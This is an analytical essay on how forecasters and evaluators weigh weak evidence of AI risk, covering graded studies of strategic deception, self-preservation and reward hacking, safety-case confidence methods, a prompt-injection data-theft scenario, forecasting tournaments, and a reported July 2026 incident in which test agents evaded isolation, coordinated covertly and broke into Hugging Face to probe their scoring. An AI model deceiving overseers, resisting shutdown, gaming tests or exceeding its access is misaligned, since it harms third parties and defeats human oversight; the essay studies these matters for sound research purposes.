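Some critics of AI forecasts want to set aside narrative arguments entirely, such as the parables in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *AI 2027*, which tells a story about the next few years and supports it with predictive models. They argue that a story persuades by seeming coherent, but its existence is no evidence that the world works as it describes, since anyone can write another with a different ending. They object to the models on similar grounds, because a modeller with no data for her inputs can adjust them until she gets whatever result she wants.

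In one of the book's parables, alchemists keep trying to turn lead into gold even though the king will execute anyone who fails, along with their whole village. One reader took the gold to stand for godlike AI that nobody can build, and the king's threat for bankruptcy. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for AI that shares human goals, and the executions for what happens if we fail to make it. A story that fits both readings equally well has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between them.

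The critics are right that presenting a forecast as a story adds no evidence for it. But most scenarios also contain claims about causes, such as that companies will use AI to speed up AI research, and a reader can judge each of these separately from the plot. If she sets the whole work aside, she loses those claims too, including any that are well supported. And if someone's forecast was close to zero because she couldn't imagine any route to catastrophe, a story that describes a plausible one can reasonably change her mind.

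A ban on stories would also have to apply to both sides. A forecaster who discards every scenario that ends in disaster may still be relying on a story, perhaps one in which people always notice a new technology's dangers in time. Some institutions have good reasons to refuse whole classes of weak evidence, as courts do when they expect jurors to misjudge it. A forecaster who knows she gets carried away by fiction has a similar reason to avoid it. But if she trusts herself to analyze a scenario, she can ignore the plot and give each causal claim whatever small weight its evidence supports.

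## How do evaluators grade evidence of AI risk and set some aside?

A forecaster working alone can decide case by case how much weak evidence should change her estimate. People who assess AI risk for a regulator or a company usually need fixed rules, so that others can check their conclusions and apply the same rules to new evidence. These rules determine in advance whether an evaluator drops weak evidence, limits its influence or carries it through to the final answer.

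Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, apply rules of this kind to 19 experimental studies. By their definition, a developer loses control of an AI system when the developer can no longer reliably predict or steer its behaviour. This definition covers far more than existential catastrophe, since a system could behave unpredictably without doing much harm. They concentrate on systems that seek power and resist correction, and leave out the slower route in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI. They draw on published accounts of how developers might lose control to identify eight properties that would contribute to it, such as strategic deception and resistance to shutdown.

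### From scores to verdicts

Three members of the team scored each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether the test measures the property it claims to measure. A model that lies in an experiment may be deceiving people strategically, or it may be playing a role that the prompt suggested.
- Content validity is whether the test covers all the important parts of the property.
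- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment, for systems in ordinary use.

The possible scores were "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient", and a majority vote settled each one. Some studies test several properties, so the 19 studies give 25 separate findings and 75 scores. The team then graded each finding as follows:

1. If any of its three scores is "insufficient", the finding is "speculative".
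2. If at least two scores are "reasonable" and none is "insufficient", the finding is "highly plausible" when it supports the property and "highly implausible" when it counts against it.
3. Any other finding is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its direction.

"Speculative" here describes evidence too poor or too contradictory to support a verdict. An argument about future systems can be speculative in the ordinary sense and still be strong.

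The last step combines the findings on each property. A property is "highly plausible" if at least one finding is highly plausible and no usable finding counts against the property, even weakly. It is "weakly plausible" if the best evidence is weak and most of it supports the property. The same rules apply in reverse to "implausible". If all the findings are speculative, or if roughly equal numbers support and oppose the property, it is "speculative".

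For example, six studies tested situational awareness, a system's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. Phuong and colleagues found that models failed situational awareness tasks in a constrained environment. Their study scored "reasonable" for construct and content validity and "caution" for external validity, so it was graded "highly implausible". Two other studies also counted against the property but scored "caution" for all three kinds of validity, so they were graded "weakly implausible".

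Three studies supported the property. Two scored "caution" on every measure and were rated "weakly plausible". The third reported that models can often detect when they are being tested. All three raters judged its construct validity "insufficient" because the models might have memorised public test questions from their training data, which made the finding speculative. That left three usable findings against the property and two in favour, so the verdict was "weakly implausible" rather than "highly implausible".

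The table gives the results for all eight properties. The counts include the speculative findings.

| Property | What the system does | Findings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Makes and carries out plans by itself | 3 for | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creates and maintains copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursues an unintended goal that did well in training | 1 for | Weakly plausible |
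| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a badly specified reward | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Uses knowledge of itself and its situation | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs to achieve something | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

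No property or single finding reached "highly plausible". Uuk and colleagues call the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They did not calculate this overall rating from the eight verdicts, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine.

### What the grades leave out

These labels describe the direction and quality of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues warn that they are not probabilities. "Weakly plausible" means that some evidence supports loss of control but has serious limitations, not that loss of control is unlikely. A forecaster therefore has no basis for translating the label into a number such as 10% or 30%.

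The labels also don't show how much evidence there is. Strategic deception and goal misgeneralization are both "weakly plausible", although seven findings bear on deception and one on misgeneralization. Suppose that the findings are independent, and that each weakly plausible finding has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and each weakly implausible one has a ratio of 1/1.5. Deception has four weakly plausible findings and one weakly implausible one, for a combined ratio of about 3.4, compared with 1.5 for misgeneralization. The real gap is probably smaller, because most of the deception studies share a weakness: researchers told the model to pursue a goal or strongly guided it towards deception.

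Speculative findings lose even more weight. The rules set aside four of the 25 findings, all of which supported the property in question. In three of those cases, only two of the three raters gave the decisive "insufficient" rating, so one changed vote would have kept the finding in. Fourteen of the 25 findings received at least one "insufficient" rating, which suggests that a slightly different panel could have excluded a different set.

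Two of the four excluded findings concern strategic deception. If each deserved a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and they were independent, leaving them out would change the odds by a factor of 1.44, or about half a bit of evidence. That is a small loss for one property, but applying the same rule to a long list of imperfect experiments could discard a good deal of evidence. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise readers to note the direction of a finding even when it is labeled "speculative".

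The rule has some merit, however. If a test doesn't measure deception at all, its result has a likelihood ratio of 1, however striking it looks. The team also chose studies partly for their influence on debates about AI safety, so the list probably contains too many dramatic positive results. Small overestimates would add up across such a one-sided list, and throwing out the worst studies limits that error.

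The raters' scores were only moderately reliable. The raters all agreed on 60% of the 75 scores and split three ways on only one. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.24. But 79% of individual ratings were "caution", which makes kappa hard to interpret, and a measure designed for such lopsided ratings gave 0.67. The raters may also have been less independent than they appear, because they could see the same AI-generated lists of possible flaws in each study.

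### Stricter and more generous raters

Uuk and colleagues considered what a stricter or more generous rater would conclude, to see how much the verdicts depend on the raters. Under strict scoring, all six "weakly plausible" properties except strategic deception become speculative. Under generous scoring, strategic deception and agency become "highly plausible". Situational awareness moves the most, from "highly implausible" under strict scoring to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring, and it is the only property that switches between implausible and plausible.

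Some of these alternative verdicts are hard to derive from the published rules. A generous rater can raise a study's scores but can't remove a negative finding. Three usable findings would still count against situational awareness, and at most three would support it, so the rules should make it speculative rather than "weakly plausible". One finding would still count against strategic deception, which should rule out "highly plausible". The "highly implausible" verdict on situational awareness is possible only if the strict rater discards both usable positive findings and leaves the strongest negative one unchanged. The exercise shows that the verdicts are sensitive to judgment, but the exact range it gives is less reliable.

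### Tests that nobody should run

None of the 25 findings scored "reasonable" for external validity. This may never change for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of autonomous replication would let an AI system try to copy itself onto other people's computers, and no responsible researcher would run it. Uuk and colleagues therefore suggest that evidence for an ability may be weak because stronger tests would be unsafe, even if systems have the ability.

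Their rules still allow a strong verdict in such cases, since a study needs only two "reasonable" scores out of three. The strongest study of situational awareness reached "highly implausible" with only "caution" for external validity. But safety restrictions can also lower content validity by forcing researchers to test parts of a task separately. This makes it easier to find good evidence against a dangerous ability than for it. If a system fails an essential part of replication, it can't complete the whole process, but it might pass every part separately and still fail to combine them.

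Evidence that AI systems lack an ability also goes out of date faster than evidence that they have one. The studies cover models available up to mid-2025, which were already a generation behind the most capable systems when Uuk and colleagues wrote, and the verdicts exclude anything AI systems did outside the laboratory in 2026. If a 2025 model could persuade people under test conditions, later models probably can too, but a 2025 model's failure on a test of situational awareness is much weaker evidence about its successors. Uuk and colleagues therefore describe their verdicts as a baseline for monitoring, and they don't think weak results from current systems refute theoretical arguments about more capable ones.

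### Safety cases

When a developer has to show that a system is safe, gaps in the evidence count against the claim of safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine how much confidence to place in such an argument. They use a method that Bloomfield and Rushby outlined in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which ties confidence to the number and severity of the doubts that people have considered and dealt with.

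Their example is a hypothetical argument that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. One part claims that the developer would need at most seven days to detect such an attack and take the system offline. This rests on three smaller claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the company shuts the system down within one more day. The argument also needs side-claims, including that there are no delays between these stages and that a successful drill shows what would happen in a real emergency.

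The evaluator first judges how well the evidence supports each of the basic claims. If the support is strong enough, she treats the claim as true and then checks the logic. Because a claim might have been probable before anyone collected the evidence, Barrett and colleagues recommend comparing its probability before and after. A test that raises a claim's probability from 94% to 95% adds very little support. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how much support is enough, and the answer probably depends on how dangerous the system is.

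Other people then look for doubts about the argument. They might find evidence that executives would ignore the shutdown procedure under commercial pressure. If the developer can't answer a serious doubt like this, or an investigation of it is inconclusive, the claim it affects becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim above it, including the claim that the system is safe. A minor doubt can remain, but someone has to assess the risk it leaves and explicitly accept it. That may be impossible for a new kind of attack, which nobody can yet describe.

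### Two ways to add up doubts

Once the logic has passed, the evaluator can calculate a level of confidence. The seven-day claim has seven components: the evidence for each of the three smaller claims, a side-claim about each piece of evidence, and the side-claim that there are no delays. Barrett and colleagues compare two ways to combine them. The product method multiplies the probabilities:

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

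The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each component is wrong, and subtracts the total from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

If the answer is negative, the evaluator reports zero. The next table shows both results when the seven components are equally well supported.

| Confidence in each component | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
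| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 80% | 21% | 0% |

A developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% confidence in the whole claim, under either method. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult for claims about the future behaviour of companies and attackers, and the seven components are only a small part of a full safety case. With their less favourable illustrative figures, the product method gave 20% confidence and the sum of doubts gave 0%.

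The methods differ most when confidence is low, partly because they make different assumptions about how the doubts are related. The simple product is correct if the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues say that the sum of doubts also assumes independence, but it gives a lower bound on confidence however the components are related, because the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. If each component has a 90% chance of being right, the true confidence ranges from 30%, the figure in the table, when no two ever fail together, to 90% when they always fail together. The product gives 48%, and budgets or staff shared between the three stages could make the true figure higher or lower than that.

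As with the collider, low confidence in a safety argument doesn't mean disaster is likely. The developer might take eight days instead of seven and still prevent serious harm, so a forecaster also needs to estimate how likely harm is if the seven-day claim is false.

Both calculations also penalize thoroughness, because adding a relevant but uncertain claim always lowers the result. A forecaster can lower a product in the same way by listing more premises. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections, but these bring back the subjective judgment that the calculation was supposed to limit. A better remedy, where available, is a second, independent line of evidence that would be enough by itself.

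The probabilities in the calculation are often guesses. Barrett and colleagues tried to make them reproducible by asking 50 copies of a language model, playing 40 kinds of expert, to estimate how likely each of eight doubts was to hold up. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and across ten runs the results typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. As with Kauk's 241 models, such agreement is very little evidence of accuracy. A test on 100 questions with known answers gave better evidence, because the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. But those questions resolved clearly and soon, unlike many doubts about safety.

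Practitioners tend to distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an alternative that measures the share of the doubts raised that a developer has resolved. This avoids inventing probabilities, but a developer could improve a score of 8 out of 10 to 9 out of 11 by raising and resolving a trivial doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute figures from their method mean little, and recommend using it to compare versions of an argument or find its weakest parts.

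### Estimating each step of a scenario

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticizes safety cases because a single weak step can undermine the whole argument, and because developers can define a system's use so narrowly that the argument leaves out serious dangers. The paper proposes a method based on probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate, for example, how likely a sequence of failures is to damage a nuclear reactor's core.

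An assessor considers a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, she writes scenarios that lead step by step to some harm. For example, an attacker could plant a document with hidden instructions among the outside documents that a company's AI assistant reads. The assistant stores the document, later retrieves it while answering a routine question, and sends confidential data to the attacker. The assessor gives the harm one of six severity levels and assigns likelihood levels to the relevant steps.

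Each likelihood level is a range of probabilities, because an exact probability for something unprecedented would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But using ranges makes the result very imprecise. If three steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, given the steps before them, the chance that all three happen is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to include a step even when the evidence for it is thin, arguing that waiting for direct evidence would leave regulators unaware of new dangers. Assessors can rely on historical parallels, related measurements and structured expert judgment, as long as they record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. For the most uncertain pathways, they can describe the causal links without giving numbers. Wisakanto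 and colleagues aim to cover many possible dangers roughly, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer to the wrong one.

When members of a team disagree, they examine one another's reasoning and select the highest reasonable estimate, so as not to underestimate the risk. This can have a large effect if they do it at every step. Suppose a scenario has three steps, and the team's typical estimate for each is 20% but the highest reasonable one is 30%. The typical estimates give the scenario a probability of 0.8%, and the highest ones give 2.7%. With five such steps, the second figure would be nearly eight times the first. An engineer may want such a safety margin, but it isn't an estimate of what will happen. The tool that implements the method was also still in early user testing, so it had no record of accurate estimates.

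### One weak study, several answers

Suppose researchers show that an AI system can copy itself to another computer, but only in a simplified environment with the normal security switched off. The study is relevant to whether the system could escape its developer's control, but its external validity is poor. The table shows how evaluators would treat the study under each approach.

| Approach | Treatment of the study | Effect on the conclusion |
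|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues, external validity "insufficient" | Drop it as speculative | None, if there are other usable studies |
| Uuk and colleagues, external validity "caution" and no more than one "reasonable" score | Cap it at "weakly plausible" | Can tip or balance a verdict, but never produce a strong one |
| Safety case, checking the logic | Record it as a doubt about the claim that the system can't escape | If nobody can answer the doubt, the whole safety claim is unsupported |
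| Safety case, sum of doubts | Lower the confidence in one component | Lowers the result by the same number of points, down to zero |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Use it to help choose a likelihood level for one step | Carries through to the estimate for the scenario |

The same study can therefore be worthless as evidence of danger but enough to defeat a claim of safety, because the people applying these rules want to know different things. Uuk and colleagues want to know whether experiments have established a property, and a poor experiment can't establish one. A developer who claims that a system is unable to escape has to answer even a poor experiment that suggests it can. Wisakanto and colleagues need an estimate for every step, and a poor experiment may be the best information they have.

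To update on a study, a forecaster needs its likelihood ratio. If she judges the ratio to be 1.2, she should raise a forecast of 5% to about 5.9%. A label such as "speculative" or "unsupported" doesn't tell her the ratio, so she needs to look at the study itself.

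## What does the record show about speculative arguments?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction, but many people who make such forecasts have also predicted what AI would do within a few years, and the dates for some of those predictions have passed.

The largest collection of speculative arguments comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made short-range and long-range forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and of a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, at 12%. The median superforecaster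 gave 0.38% and 2.13%.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they would never face embarrassment for being wrong, than if they were ideal reasoners weighing evidence. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated other people's long-term forecasts.

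The first of these findings does not necessarily count against the forecasters, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it far surpasses humans should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain away, although it concerns how well they understood other forecasters rather than AI.

### Who underestimated AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them. Four concerned what AI systems could do: three standard tests (MATH, with competition mathematics problems; MMLU, with exam questions in many subjects; and QuALITY, with questions about long texts) and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what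 actually happened, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

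Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. They had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

Treating each group as one forecaster turns these figures into likelihood ratios. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the other three ratios are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. The product of all four is about 65, or six bits of evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. But the four results are far from independent, because all of them would follow if language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as a single surprise, they provide between one and two bits.

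Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the climate questions, the reverse of the AI results. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, so the results don't support a general rule of trusting experts who predict rapid change in their own field.

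Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Neither group beat either of two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, but no more accurate than the trend formula.

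The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the people who had forecast best so far were about as worried as the rest. This weakens the case for dismissing the experts' 3% because superforecasters have better track records, or the superforecasters' 0.38% because they misjudged AI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a different reason to favour the superforecasters. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for one kind of catastrophe tended to give high estimates for others, even seemingly unrelated ones. This suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each danger. The paper argues that a superforecaster who is too optimistic in general will find out when her forecasts fail, but an expert's work may never correct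 her pessimism.

The argument has some merit, but the same correlation would appear if the calmer participants were the ones whose outlook distorted their forecasts. Superforecasters also get their feedback from events common enough to happen, so they can't have learned from it whether 0.4% or 3% is the better estimate for an event nobody has seen.

### Two months of organized disagreement

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that tested this. They called it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. A version of the paper appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

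The project had 22 participants, 11 of them sceptics and 11 concerned about AI risk. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all given less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI in the tournament. The organizers chose them for their well-argued forecasts and collaborative manner. The organizers expected the concerned participants to give more than a 10% chance, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a common concern.

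The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be decisive. Everyone then debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Unlike many definitions, this one excludes a future in which billions of people survive under permanent control by AI systems.

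| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians started about 8.4 bits apart and finished 7.7 bits apart. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because, they said, governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six mentioned a better understanding of the base rate at which other species went extinct after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

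Each group could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

### Questions that could narrow the gap

Participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and might change people's minds about 2100. The organizers collected quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened.

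One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with a typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

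| Forecaster | Chance of such a finding | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The finding would widen the disagreement between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly move. If there is no such finding, Yael will become less worried and the gap will shrink. Across both possibilities, learning the answer should close about 5% of their disagreement. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a change of more than three bits, but that sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding.

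No single question that the organizers tried would have closed much of the gap. One reason is that the sceptics started so low that they couldn't expect to move far. A forecaster at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because a larger chance would put their average future forecast above 0.1%. A better question may still exist. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one forecaster is at 1% and another at 40%, but both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Finding out whether it did would bring their forecasts almost completely together. The real groups had no such shared test. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies and demonstrations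 of harmful power-seeking. The concerned group said they would be much less worried if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said this wouldn't change their forecasts at all.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The median probability they gave that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

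### Arguments with many theoretical steps

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to how the groups treated theory. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics would revise their forecasts after a real demonstration of a dangerous ability, even if a theoretical argument had already predicted it.

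This distrust doesn't produce a low forecast by itself, because someone who sets an argument aside still needs a fallback estimate. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both starting points are analogies, so the sceptics still relied on speculation after rejecting the longer arguments. The project couldn't show which attitude to theory leads to better forecasts.

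The study's results also can't be generalized very far. The organizers picked people because they disagreed strongly, so neither 20% nor 0.12% represents experts or superforecasters as a whole. The median AI expert in the tournament gave only 3% for extinction. The tournament was less selective, but about 42% of its experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Expertise in AI may therefore explain less of the gap between the two groups than it seems to.

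### Unfamiliarity or disagreement?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, proposes the simpler explanation that many sceptical experts don't know the arguments. He surveyed 111 people with experience or publications in AI, and their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that someone could always switch them off. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

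About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue similar subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

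The survey gives this explanation only modest support. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who already fears AI has more reason to read about it. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded his work.

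Field also gave each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI, included for comparison. None changed participants' views much. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against his explanation, at least for its own participants. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points.

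Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, look for the source of the disagreement in public statements. They used several language models to extract conclusions and supporting premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many prominent figures in AI have appeared. They then compared optimists with pessimists, including pairs who had never debated each other. On existential risk, they had 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. For each clash, they looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that wouldn't be resolved by settling another disagreement.

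| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Roughly two thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes and forecasts, where arguments about AI are most likely to depend on something nobody has observed. Most of the remaining disagreements were about definitions. The speakers spent much of their time on present facts but disagreed about them relatively rarely.

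The paper's main example is the disagreement between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun considers the catastrophic risks overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superhuman AI. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of good AI systems could recover from a failure, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies when the first failure may leave no chance to correct it.

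LeCun gives three parallel arguments for his conclusion, while Yampolskiy gives a single argument that seems to need all its parts. Across every topic in the interviews, though, pessimistic conclusions had only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 and 5.47 respectively. If every premise were necessary and had a 90% chance of being true, arguments of those lengths would hold 54% and 56% of the time.

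These figures depend on how language models classified the premises, although two people checked the extraction for thirty speakers. In about three quarters of the arguments, speakers left premises unstated and the models had to supply them. Guests on one podcast also aren't a fair sample of either side.

### Speculative claims that have come due

Some claims in the older debate about AI can now be checked. For years, many people answered warnings about AI by saying that developers would keep a powerful system on an isolated computer. Those giving the warnings replied that someone would connect it to the internet because that would make it more useful. They were right, and companies now sell agents that browse the web, run programs and use other people's software. The related claim that AI systems would find ways round the safeguards meant to contain them has also held up, as an incident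 in July 2026 showed.

The prediction of a very sudden takeoff has done worse so far. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks or less. AI has since advanced fast by most standards, but over years and through many models from several competing companies. This is evidence against an early jump by a small project, but weaker evidence against a jump that begins only when AI systems can do most AI research by themselves.

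Two successes and one partial failure don't establish a success rate, because nobody has a complete list of the speculative claims people have made about AI, and anyone who chooses examples today already knows how they turned out. The tournament gives better evidence because its organizers fixed the questions in advance.

Confirming a premise raises a forecast of catastrophe only to the extent that the forecaster had doubted it. Carlsmith gave a probability of 65% to his first premise, that it would become possible and affordable to build strategically capable planning systems. If that premise came true and his other figures stayed the same, the product of his premises' probabilities would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. Someone who had given the premise 95% would raise their forecast much less. The later premises, about whether such systems escape correction and disempower humanity, would still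 be uncertain.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is unusual because its authors attached dates and numbers to many claims and later graded themselves. In early 2026 they estimated that the quantities they had predicted were progressing at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 were on track. At that pace, an event the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around mid-2029.

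This is a fairly good result for such a detailed scenario. Its authors were too early but not wildly wrong about the direction. The qualitative grades deserve more caution, because descriptions are easier than numbers to interpret generously, and the authors graded their own work. The grading also covers only the first months of the story. The claims that matter most to its ending, about AI systems that deceive their developers and take control, come later and don't follow from a correct forecast of test scores.

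### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

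The incident is strong evidence that isolation can fail and that agents can coordinate without permission. It is less clear whether it supports the argument that AI systems will seek power. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so even a system that doesn't seek power for its own sake may take access or resources that nobody gave it in pursuit of an ordinary goal. The agents fit this description quite well, since they broke into another company to learn about a scoring system.

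The agents' behavior also fits a narrower explanation, that training had taught them to go to great lengths to score well on tests. On that view, they were seeking information about one particular scorer and might not have been seeking wider or lasting control. They were also already performing hacking tasks, which makes a break-in less surprising than it would have been from an agent booking flights. Evidence that they tried to keep their access, gather resources unrelated to the test or resist shutdown would better distinguish the two explanations.

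Suppose a forecaster thinks an incident like this had a 30% chance of happening by now if AI systems generally tend to seek power, and a 20% chance if they only exploit their tests. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. If she previously thought a general tendency to seek power was 30% likely, she should raise that to 39%. She shouldn't apply the ratio 700 times, because the agents were communicating with one another and probably shared much of their training.

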